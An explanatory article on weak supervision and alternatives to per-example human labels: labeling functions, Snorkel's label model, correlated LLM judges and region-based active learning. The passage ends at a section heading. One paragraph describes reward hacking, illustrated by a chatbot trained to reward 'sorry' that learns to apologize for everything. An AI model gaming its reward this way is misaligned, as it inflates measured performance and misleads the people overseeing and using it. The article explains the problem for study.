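# Rule-level and region-level feedback as an alternative to per-example human labels

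## Labels, rules, regions and principles as kinds of human feedback

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgment by a person that a learning system uses to adjust its behavior. Most of these judgments are instance labels, which each cover a single case, as when someone marks an email as spam or picks the better of two chatbot answers. A person can also cover many cases at once by writing a rule in code, judging a whole group of similar cases, or writing a general principle for a language model to apply. This saves labor, but it is risky because someone who writes a rule that applies to ten thousand cases has usually looked at only a few dozen of them.

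### How instance labels train a model

The simplest use of instance labels is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. The classifier takes in a set of features for each case, which for an email might be its words, its length and the sender's address, and computes a probability for every class. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the human label and computes a loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the labeled class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the classifier's internal weights, over all the labeled cases, to reduce the average loss. The classifier can then sort unlabeled cases.

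Chatbots need a different kind of label, because an answer to a request for help with nerves before a presentation belongs to no correct class. Instead, people see two answers to the same prompt, and their choice between them is the instance label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these choices to improve the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward the kind of answer that scores well.

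The middle step rests on a formula from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If $y_1$ scores 2 and $y_2$ scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses $y_1$ is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if they chose $y_1$ and 1.31 if they chose $y_2$. In the second case, training raises the score of $y_2$ and lowers that of $y_1$.

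Once trained, the reward model scores answers that no person reads. So even this method extends a limited number of human judgments to many answers, though the model does the generalizing and people only judge pairs. Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy at best. The method is one part of how developers now train a language model after its initial training on text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers against a rule, such as whether the result of a math problem matches an answer key.

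### Three ways to judge many cases at once

To compare these kinds of feedback, suppose a support team has 10,000 customer messages and wants to know which are complaints so it can train a classifier to sort future ones. Suppose also that 2,000 of the 10,000 are complaints, though the team does not know this yet. At ten seconds a message, labeling them all by hand would take about 28 hours.

One employee instead writes a keyword rule that labels a message a complaint if it contains the word "refund" and otherwise gives no label. A small program like this is called a labeling function, and it abstains when it gives no label. The employee chooses the condition and the label, and the program applies them to all 1,000 messages containing the word in under a second. It checks only for the word, so "Thank you for the quick refund" gets the same label as "I want a refund, now." The employee will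 also need other rules, including at least one for messages that are not complaints, because a classifier needs examples of both classes to learn the difference. Data programming, a method for training on many such functions, combines their votes statistically.

A second employee judges a region, a set of cases marked off by feature values or by similarity. The region here is "short messages from customers refunded this week", which someone has to define precisely as, say, messages of fewer than 20 words from customers refunded in the last seven days. The employee skims a handful of the 400 messages that fit and labels the whole region as complaints, and the machine applies that label to all 400. Alternatively, the employee gives a proportion label, an estimate that about 70% of these messages are complaints. The training procedure then adjusts the classifier until it classifies close to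 70% of the region as complaints. The machine has to work out which messages those are.

In active learning, an algorithm chooses what to ask people, and sometimes it proposes the region. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an instance query, about one case, from a region query, about a whole part of the feature space. A region query usually consists of conditions on the value ranges of features, because the person answering has to be able to read it. A batch of 400 messages is not a region query, since the person would still label each message separately.

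A third employee writes a principle: "A complaint is a message in which the customer is unhappy with something the company did or failed to do." A language model, called a grader, reads each message alongside this principle and answers yes or no. This method requires the most interpretation by the model of the three. The grader has to decide whether "Great, a third broken kettle" expresses unhappiness, and whether a courier's mistake is something the company did. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, trains a chatbot on judgments that a model makes using a list of such principles. Developers can also break a principle into a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that the grader checks one by one.

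All of this also applies to ranking answers, not just sorting messages. Both *Constitutional* graders and code can pick the better of two answers. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), the labeling functions vote on pairs of answers and abstain past a chosen cutoff. One of these functions compares the answers' lengths.

### Coverage, precision and boundary errors

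A rule's coverage is the share of all cases on which it gives a verdict, and its precision is the share of those verdicts that are correct. Cases on which the rule abstains do not count against its precision.

The "refund" rule labels 1,000 of 10,000 messages, so its coverage is 10%. If 800 of the 1,000 are complaints, its precision is 80%. The other 200 are cases of over-inclusion, where the rule applies a label that its author would reject. The employee who wrote it was thinking of customers demanding their money back, but the word also appears in thank-you notes and in questions about how long a refund takes. Another 1,200 complaints never mention a refund. These are cases of under-inclusion, where the rule applies no label but its author would have wanted one. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion are both boundary errors, and regions and principles have them too.

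The obvious repair for under-inclusion is a wider rule. Suppose the employee adds the words "order" and "delivery".

| Judgment | Messages labeled | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Complaints missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "refund" | 1,000 | 10% | 800 | 200 | 80% | 1,200 |
| Contains "refund", "order" or "delivery" | 3,000 | 30% | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% | 200 |
| Short message, refund this week | 400 | 4% | 280 | 120 | 70% | 1,720 |

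The wider rule catches 1,000 more complaints and makes 1,000 more mistakes. The introductory tutorial for Snorkel, a software system for writing labeling functions, includes a similar tradeoff in finding spam among YouTube comments. The phrase "check out" is a good sign of spam. Shortening it to "check" also catches "Check my channel, please!", but it wrongly flags people who came back to check how many views the video had. Coverage alone is a poor guide to quality, because a rule that called every message a complaint would have 100% coverage.

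A team that codes rules still needs some instance labels, if only to get figures like those in the table, which show how good the rules are. To estimate the precision of the "refund" rule, someone has to read a sample of the messages it labels. A random sample of 100 would give an estimate within about eight percentage points either way. Missed complaints are more tedious to find because they are among the 9,000 messages the rule doesn't label, and a random 100 of those would contain about 13.

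### Why errors that share a pattern do more harm

The wider rule produces 1,800 correct labels and 1,200 wrong ones in a few minutes of work. The wrong labels are a problem because they all fall on routine questions about orders, deliveries and refunds, and the rule mislabels every such question.

Compare an employee who labels all 10,000 messages by hand and, through tiredness, gets 12% of them wrong at random. That is also 1,200 wrong labels. But among the 1,200 routine questions only about 144 have the wrong label, and the remaining 1,056 outvote them. In general, if a message of some type is truly a complaint with probability $q$, and slips flip a share $e$ of the labels, the share of "complaint" labels on that type is

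$$\tilde{q} = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $\tilde{q}$ is above one half exactly when $q$ is, so the likelier class is still the likelier label. The slips weaken the signal, so the classifier needs more labels. Under the keyword rule, however, $\tilde{q}$ is 1 for every message that contains a keyword, whatever $q$ is. Routine questions that contain a keyword therefore get no correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

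*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) calls noise feature-independent when the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the text. Errors from labeling rules usually do depend on the text. The paper's example is a rule that assigns news stories to the class "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. The condition that triggers the mistake is then a feature of the text, and a classifier can learn it as readily as it learns a correct pattern. When one class is regularly mistaken for another, the errors give the classifier what *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) calls a "more directed and hence stronger misleading signal".

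More labels from the same source do not help. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, set this out for labels written by a language model, and the argument holds for any labeling source. Let $P$ be the true distribution of labels given a text, $P_S$ the distribution that the source produces, and $\hat{P}$ what the classifier learns. Then

$$\text{error} \approx KL(P \parallel P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[KL(P_S \parallel \hat{P})\right]$$

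where $KL$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger training set shrinks the second term. The first contains no training set at all. (Random slips make the first term positive too, but as the formula for $\tilde{q}$ shows, they need not change which class comes out ahead.)

Testing can also fail to reveal patterned errors. Suppose the 7,000 messages without a keyword get correct labels, and the team tests its classifier on held-back messages labeled by the same sources. A classifier that has learned the keyword rule perfectly scores 100%, although it is wrong on 12% of messages. In the other office, a classifier that has learned the truth perfectly scores only 88%, because 12% of the test labels are slips. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) gives the same warning about data labeled by a single mechanism. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*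 (2008), Reidsma and Carletta argued that learners trained on hand-coded data can ignore disagreement that looks random but pick up disagreement with a pattern, which inflates their measured performance.

People can make systematic errors when they label. In Reidsma and Carletta's example, an annotator deciding whether "Yeah" signals agreement or merely attention leans the same way each time. According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), human label errors correlate with the text, so a model can learn them as well. An employee who counts every question about a late parcel as a complaint is applying a private rule. The advantage of hand labels here is therefore one of degree, and it is larger when several people with different habits share the work.

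### Four views and what divides them

There are four views on how best to use a person's time. The first is that people should code rules. Stanford DAWN's *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning*, a post by the group that built Snorkel, advocates supervision "at a higher level than case-by-case labeling". It argues that experts find rules easier and faster to provide, and that many lower-quality labels can train a better model than a few good ones. The second view is that people should judge regions, because they can often assess a group of cases with little more effort than a single case takes. The third is that people should state principles. Its supporters point out that keywords and word counts can't capture what it means to be unhappy with a company, and that language models can now read a sentence and apply it. The fourth is that people should label individual cases,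 because only someone looking at the actual message sees what is in it.

The value of rule-level and region-level feedback depends largely on how much labor it saves. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that a preference judgment costs about a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a language model. But people also have to spend hours writing rules, checking samples and repairing boundaries, and a few hundred well-chosen instance labels may be enough and cost less.

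A separate dispute concerns the boundaries of rules. A rule's author can fix an error only after noticing it, and the cases that break a rule tend to be ones the author did not think of while writing it. A person labeling examples one at a time will encounter those cases if the sample is large enough to include them.

Unlike a rule written in code, a principle leaves a great deal to interpretation, and the grader may read it differently from its author across thousands of cases before anyone checks. Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and preference data from models as "low-noise and high-bias", a rule of thumb that fits the distinction between scattered and patterned errors.

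Customers do not write their messages to set off the team's keyword rule, but a model trained with such a rule can learn to set it off. If the team trains a chatbot to answer complaints and rewards every reply that contains the word "sorry", the chatbot will soon apologize for everything. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to capture. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish scattered errors from patterned ones with this in mind. Random noise in a reward keeps the same error rate throughout training, while the rate of a systematic error can change because the model may learn to trigger the error or avoid it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of work on faulty automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate.

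A person can label "Thank you for the quick refund" as not a complaint, and can also give a reason, such as that the customer already has the money and is pleased about it. Herde and colleagues class such reasons as explanatory annotations and rate them the most informative kind. A reason takes more effort to write than a label, but it might help a model handle cases the person did not anticipate, where a rule without a reason tends to fail.

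## Writing rules as code: labeling functions and weak supervision

A support team that writes its rules as code soon has a dozen that overlap and contradict one another, and nobody knows how often each one is right. In 2016, Alexander Ratner, Christopher Ré and colleagues at Stanford introduced data programming, a method for turning such rules into training labels. They later built Snorkel around it.

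### Why experts might prefer rules

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) is aimed at projects where only experts can label and the task keeps changing. An expert can often state in seconds a pattern that would take hundreds of examples to convey. For example, a support manager knows that customers who write "for the third time" are usually unhappy. A labeling function is also easy to judge, because its author only has to check whether it labels cases correctly.

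Rules are also easy to edit. If the company decides that a courier's mistakes no longer count as its own, someone can change a line and run the program again, whereas with hand labels someone would have to find and reread every message about a courier.

To get within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable loss, ordinary training needs a number of hand-labeled examples that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of examples data programming needs grows at the same rate, but the examples can be unlabeled and the set of rules stays fixed. To halve its distance from the best achievable loss, the support team would need no new rules and about four times as many messages, which it may already have in its archive.

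In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) checked this on clinical notes. With the same labeling functions, increasing the number of documents from 100 to 50,000 raised the final classifier's F1 score by 8.1 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of true cases the classifier finds.

Distant supervision, a forerunner of this idea, labels text by matching it against an existing database. If the database lists two people as married, every sentence that names both is labeled as being about a marriage, even if it is about something else. Data programming treats such a match as one labeling function among several. In the Snorkel experiments on finding married couples in news articles, distant supervision alone reached an F1 of 15.4, and the full set of functions reached 54.2.

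### From a pile of rules to a classifier

The Snorkel paper illustrates the whole process with one task, finding sentences in medical abstracts that report a chemical causing a disease. Each case is a chemical and a disease that appear in the same sentence. One labeling function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word is missing. The researchers wrote 33 functions for this task, some based on wording and others on a database of known chemical effects.

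Snorkel runs every function on every case and records the results in a matrix with a row for each case and a column for each function. Each entry is a vote or an abstention. With 8,272 training cases and 33 functions, the matrix has about 273,000 entries, but nearly all are abstentions, and the average case gets 1.8 votes.

Next, the label model estimates how accurate each function is and combines the votes in each row into a probability. This is more complex than counting votes, but it means a function that is right 95% of the time can outweigh two that barely beat guessing.

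These probabilities then serve as labels for an ordinary classifier. If the label model gives a case probability $p$ of being positive, the loss on that case is

$$p\,L(+1) + (1-p)\,L(-1)$$

where $L(+1)$ is the loss the classifier would incur if the case were positive and $L(-1)$ the loss if it were negative. A label of 0.95 pulls the classifier's prediction close to certainty, and a label of 0.5 pulls it toward indecision.

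A classifier trained on the label model's output can label examples on which every function abstains. The label model uses only the functions' votes, so it has no evidence about these examples. The classifier uses the text itself and can learn words that tend to appear alongside the ones the rules look for. For example, all 33 functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," from an abstract in the dataset, but a neural network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly marked it as a case of a chemical causing a disease.

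The classifier can use a different kind of data from the labeling functions. In another experiment, the functions read radiologists' written reports, and the classifier learned from the matching X-ray images. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, was 72.0%, compared with 76.2% for a classifier trained on hand labels.

A classifier is not guaranteed to generalize this well. The 2016 proof assumes that, once the votes on a case are known, its features carry no further information about its class. If that were strictly true, the text could not help classify a sentence on which every function abstains, so the theorem does not predict the success with magnesium. On the married-couples task, the classifier did worse than the label model alone, scoring 54.2 against 57.4. On the other three text tasks, it scored between 6.5 and 20.3 points higher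 than the label model.

### Estimating accuracy without true labels

The label model has to estimate each function's accuracy (here the same as its precision) without any true labels, using only how often the functions agree. The 2016 method adjusted its estimates in many small steps to make the observed votes as probable as possible. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a short formula can calculate the accuracies directly, from three functions at a time.

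Take a set of messages, half of them complaints, and three functions that vote on every message: $+1$ for a complaint and $-1$ for anything else. Let $Y$ be the true class, also $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the vote of function $i$. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is $+1$ when the function is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y] = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

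An accuracy of 90% gives 0.8, and coin-flipping gives 0. The team cannot compute $a_i$ directly because it does not know $Y$. But $Y^2$ is always 1, so $\lambda_1\lambda_2 = (\lambda_1 Y)(\lambda_2 Y)$. If the functions make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on both classes, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$E_{12} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2] = a_1 a_2$$

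The team can compute $E_{12}$ from the votes alone, and likewise $E_{13}$ and $E_{23}$. That makes three equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

Suppose the true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, so $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Over many messages, the average products are $E_{12} = 0.48$, $E_{13} = 0.32$ and $E_{23} = 0.24$. The team then computes $a_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, which is an accuracy of 90%. Swapping the indices gives $a_2$ and $a_3$.

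The square root can be positive or negative. Three functions that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three that are right at those rates. The method therefore has to assume that the functions are, on average, better than guessing.

Now suppose the first function votes "complaint" on a message and the other two vote against. If the message is a complaint, the probability of this pattern is $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.054$. If it isn't, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.056$. Since the classes are equally common, the message has a $0.054/0.110$, or 49%, chance of being a complaint. A majority vote would reject "complaint" by two to one, but the label model gives the two classes nearly equal probability. If the third function had abstained for reasons unrelated to the class, the chance of a complaint would be 69%.

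This weighting brought a modest gain on Snorkel's six tasks. Classifiers trained on the label model's probabilities scored 0.5 to 5.5 points higher than those trained on a plain average of the votes.

### When one rule copies another

The derivation breaks down if the functions share their mistakes. Suppose someone replaces the third function with a copy of the second, which is right 80% of the time. The two copies always agree, so $E_{23} = 1$, while $E_{12}$ and $E_{13}$ are both 0.48. The formula now gives

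$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.48}{1}} = 0.48 \qquad a_2 = a_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 1}{0.48}} = 1$$

This puts the copied rule's accuracy at 100% and the first function's at 74%, when the true figures are 80% and 90%. The label model will output the copied rule's label for every message with 100% confidence, although one label in five is wrong. Deleting both copies and keeping only the first function would halve the errors.

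Two perfect functions and a third that is right 74% of the time would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement, so no procedure that uses only these votes can detect the problem, however many messages it processes.

In their 2019 paper, Ratner and colleagues gave a more extreme example with ten labeling functions. Five are copies of one another and right 50% of the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the good functions' at 50%.

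Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but partial copies are common. Snorkel's users often wrote several variations on one search pattern, or functions that used overlapping databases. On the support team, a function for "refund" and another for "money back" would both mislabel a customer's thank-you message, and their agreement would make them look more accurate than they are.

One response is to model the dependencies. The 2016 method let users declare them, such as one function correcting another. Users found this hard, so Snorkel adopted a method from *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) that infers dependencies from the votes. When there are many functions and most are independent, the method can detect a dependent pair because the two agree far more often than their agreement with the rest would predict. To test this, Ratner and colleagues pooled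 125 functions written by different people, many of them probably redundant. The label model scored 56.6 when it accounted for correlations, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's functions. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) introduced a later method that scored up to 4.64 F1 points higher than assuming independence.

Modeling dependencies can also make the final classifier worse. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, chose 135 one-word and two-word rules for judging movie reviews, and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. They used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies, such as "not worth" correcting "worth", and added these to the label model. The first few made little difference to the classifier, but adding more than a handful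 lowered its AUC by up to 8 points compared with ignoring dependencies. They suspect that the rules were already close to independent.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues recommend keeping a small hand-labeled set for comparing label models. Such a set is also the simplest way to guard against a copied rule. Someone who labels 100 random messages will find the rule wrong on about 20 of them, so its accuracy cannot be 100%.

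### The Snorkel user study

Ratner and colleagues tested whether writing labeling functions is a better use of time than labeling by hand. They invited biomedical researchers to a two-day workshop. All could program in Python, but they had little or no experience with Snorkel. On the first day, which lasted seven hours, the participants spent two and a half hours writing labeling functions to find married couples in news articles.

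For comparison, the organizers used crowdworkers' labels for the same task. At ten seconds a label, seven hours of work yields about 2,500 labels, so they drew 15 random sets of that size and trained a classifier on each.

| | Labeling functions | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing or labeling | 2.5 hours | 7 hours |
| Mean F1 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best F1 | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst F1 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

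Of the 14 participants with results, eight matched or beat the hand-labeled baseline. The median participant wrote only ten labeling functions, and the median function was two lines long.

Snorkel's best-known claims, that experts build models 2.8 times faster and with 45.5% better performance, come from the first two rows of the table. The speed claim leaves out the time spent on instruction. With instruction included, both approaches took a full day, so the time saving only appears on the second project. The performance claim does compare a full day of each approach.

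The baseline was fairly weak, though. Only about 8% of the pairs in the training data were married couples, so a random set of 2,500 labels contained about 200 positive examples. A labeler who could search for likely couples would have found more in the same time. The participants also had some labeled cases to check their functions against. In the paper's main experiments on this task, that development set contained 2,796 pairs, more than any of the hand-labeled training sets. People disagree about whether to simply train on such labels, and *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) examines the question on more realistic tasks.

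Results also depended heavily on who wrote the functions. The organizers' set scored 54.2, the same as a classifier trained on the full hand-labeled dataset and far above the average participant. The participants with the lowest scores tended to have too few functions that voted "not married". Words that signal a marriage are easy to list, but a sentence about two unmarried people is much harder to characterize.

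### Ten rules for a job search engine

By 2020, according to Fu and colleagues, Gmail and AI products at Apple were using weak supervision. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) describes in detail a more recent case, LinkedIn's job search. The search model learned from users' clicks and applications, which favor jobs that attract attention even when they are a poor match. An in-house team labeled 4,500 search results as "extremely irrelevant" or not, which was far too few to train a model with tens of millions of parameters but enough to evaluate rules.

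LinkedIn created ten labeling functions. One checks that a job title in the query also appears in the title of the job, and another that the job is within one level of the user's seniority. The label model then weights each possible vote by how well it separates the hand-labeled results:

$$w = \log\frac{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{irrelevant})}{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{relevant})}$$

This formula does not use agreement between functions, so copying a rule cannot raise its estimated accuracy. The model still assumes the functions are independent, though, so it would count the copied vote twice. Vasudevan calculates that about 400 labeled records are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often a function gives a particular vote.

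On held-out hand labels, the label model reached an AUC of 86%. LinkedIn used it to adjust the labels on hundreds of millions of training records and retrained the search model. In live use, rule-based checks found 9% to 15% fewer mismatched jobs, and positive ratings from recruiters rose by 11%. The ratings are better evidence than the rule-based checks, since rules had also shaped the training data. An early version reduced revenue, and the version that met the company's goals did not adjust the labels of advertised jobs.

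### Language models that write the rules

Writing labeling functions takes effort, but language models can now do much of it. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) compares functions written by code-generating models with human-designed ones on a standard benchmark and reports promising results. *DALL* (2026) instead lets non-programmers specify functions without code.

In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that labeling functions generated by language models tend to be shallow because they rely on keywords and local patterns. Their system, EXPONA, combines three types of function. The first consists of keyword rules that a language model writes from a description of the task. The second consists of small classifiers, trained on a few labeled cases, that learn word statistics and abstain when their confidence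 is low. The third uses a pretrained model's representations of meaning. EXPONA then filters out functions with poor estimated accuracy or coverage.

Across eleven text datasets, EXPONA's functions covered 98.9% of cases on average, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier automatic methods. Final classifiers trained on its labels scored 3% to 46% higher than those trained on labels from the earlier methods. Part of this gain comes from labels on individual cases, which EXPONA uses to train some of its functions and to set the confidence levels at which they abstain. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) also uses labeled cases, but to repair functions.

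### Programs that judge answers

Language models also write programs that grade the output of other models. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 programs that score a chatbot's answer on qualities such as structure, readability and relevance to the question. For each pair of answers, every program voted for the one it scored higher, and Snorkel's label model combined the votes. The programs cost about five cents in total, while having a language model judge every pair would have cost between $133 and $300 for each of the three datasets.

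The programs' labels were worse than the language model's in most respects. Huang and colleagues trained small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on pairs of answers. With one dataset, the reward model trained on the programs' labels picked the better answer in 67% of ordinary chat cases and 46% of reasoning cases, against 95% and 74% for the one trained on the language model's labels. The programs' labels gave better results on a set of difficult chat questions in two of the three comparisons. In one of those two, though, both reward models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with 41% for the programs' labels and 38% for the language model's.

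In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate each criterion in written rubrics into code. On a dataset about the quality of arguments, the best of nine sets of programs picked the better answer 91% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.5 judging directly. On medical answers, the best set was right 53% of the time, against 64% for GPT-5.5. People can inspect the code, and Dhole and colleagues found one function that declared a maximum score of 20 when its parts added up to 19.

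Programs do better when a language model writes new ones for each query. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) applied this to search results that trained assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already graded. For each query, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the assessors' guidelines and wrote three programs to grade passages. Each passage's label was the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. Writing the programs cost between 17 and 49 cents a query, and they could then grade any number of passages for free. That makes them cheaper than a language model judge once a query has more than about 200 to 350 passages.

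On three collections of short passages, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it read each passage. They did worse on longer documents. In a collection of Covid research, their agreement with the assessors was 0.51, against 0.68 for Sonnet, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Writing several programs doesn't always prevent errors, because they can all miss the same thing. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage said, "Think of anything in your wall that's not insulation as a bridge." The assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2 out of 3, but every program searched for a phrase like "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", which the passage doesn't contain, so the final grade was 0. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", however, the programs correctly gave a 0 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse",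 while Sonnet gave it a 2.

Hand labels help here too. Giving Opus 16 graded passages per query before it wrote its programs raised agreement on the three short-passage collections by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels. However, these passages were spread across the grades, and selecting them that way requires already knowing the grades. An assessor could instead label the three passages that rank highest in a keyword search, but using those changed agreement by at most 0.03.

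### Language models as voters

A language model can also act as a labeling function. It votes on each case, and a label model combines its vote with those of other models. This avoids brittle keywords but brings back the problem of the copied rule, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how similar. They took five open-weight models, gave each of them two different prompts, and had the resulting ten judges choose the better answer in 1,133 pairs with known verdicts. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

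$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

These ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Stronger models shared even more of their errors. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models, each from a different company, averaged 92% accuracy, but its error correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge was more accurate than the panel's majority vote.

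Ignoring these correlations can make weak evidence look conclusive. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on any one pair are far from independent. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each pair once did not.

Knowing each judge's true accuracy would not solve the problem. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) constructed an example in which a label model that assumes independence has the exact accuracies of three judges but assigns near-certainty to the wrong answer. They also proved that such a model's error rate can stay above a fixed level however many judges vote. In the construction they used, every judge beats guessing, but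 on one class the judges are sometimes all wrong together, and the model treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A label model that includes the correlations can bring the error rate toward zero, and theirs outperformed the standard methods on three real tasks.

Such a model still has to get the correlations right. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating them from a small set of trusted labels and using the same labels to choose a voting method. They applied a selection procedure of this kind to eight more datasets, using 100 human-labeled examples from each, and it selected a plain majority vote for all eight.

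## Labeling a whole region of cases at once

A person thinks of the condition for a labeling function, but in region-based active learning the algorithm proposes it. The person then judges the cases that meet the condition, usually by estimating what share of them belong to a class. Most of the examples come from medicine, where one patient's record can take a long time to read.

### The case for asking about groups

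*Ask me better questions* (Rashidi and Cook, 2011) illustrates the idea with two questions about heart disease, which *Hierarchical Active Learning with Group Proportion Feedback* (Luo and Hauskrecht, 2018) reuses. The first is whether a 39-year-old woman has heart disease, given that she has type 3 chest pain, a fasting blood sugar of 150 mg/dL and 20 more recorded features. The second is what proportion of all women between 40 and 50 with the same type of chest pain and a fasting blood sugar of 130 to 150 mg/dL have heart disease. A doctor might answer 75%.

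The second question is shorter because it can leave out features that don't matter. It is also more informative, since the answer applies to every patient in the group.

Du and Ling's *Asking Generalized Queries to Domain Experts to Improve Learning* (2010) had made a similar argument about osteoarthritis. An ordinary active learner would show the expert all 30 attributes of a patient, including her name and ID number. The expert could more easily say whether people over 50 with knee pain are likely to have the disease.

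A question can also be too general. In Du and Ling's example, the answer for people over 50 with knee pain might be "yes" with 90% probability. If the question leaves out knee pain, it covers many more people, but the probability might drop to 60%, which reveals little about any of them. The algorithm therefore has to find questions that cover many cases and still get a nearly certain answer.

### Widening a question about one case

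Du and Ling's algorithm, AGQ, starts from the case where the current classifier's prediction is least certain and looks for features to drop. It makes 100 copies of the case, gives one feature random values, and checks how much the classifier's predictions change. If they barely change, AGQ drops the feature and tries another. The remaining features form a question, which the expert answers with a probability. AGQ then generates up to 100 cases that fit the question and adds them to the training set with that probability as their label. An extended version, AGQ+, can also widen a value into a range, such as ages 50 to 65.

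On 14 public datasets, AGQ needed 36% fewer questions on average than ordinary active learning to reduce errors by the same amount. It did better on nine datasets, tied on four and lost on one, a set of chess endgames, where it needed 32% more questions. There, AGQ had filled its training set with random combinations of chess features, most of which describe impossible positions. A version of the method in *Genome-Wide Locations of Potential Epimutations Associated with Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Transgenerational Inheritance* avoids this problem by labeling existing cases that match the question.

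Some questions were long. One of AGQ+'s questions about diabetes covers women with at most two pregnancies and a glucose level above 171, but it also specifies a blood pressure of exactly 64, a body mass index of 34.1, an age of 38 and exact values for the other three features. Few doctors could judge that group differently from a single patient.

Rashidi and Cook's system, RIQY, has a similar problem. It gathers cases that resemble the most uncertain one and uses a rule-learning algorithm to describe the group. Luo and Hauskrecht measured these descriptions in *Hierarchical Active Learning with Overlapping Regions* and found that they used nearly all the features, because it takes many conditions to mark off a small, compact group. The groups also tend to contain more than one class, because an uncertain case usually lies near the boundary between classes, and so do its neighbors.

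### Spreading labels through clusters

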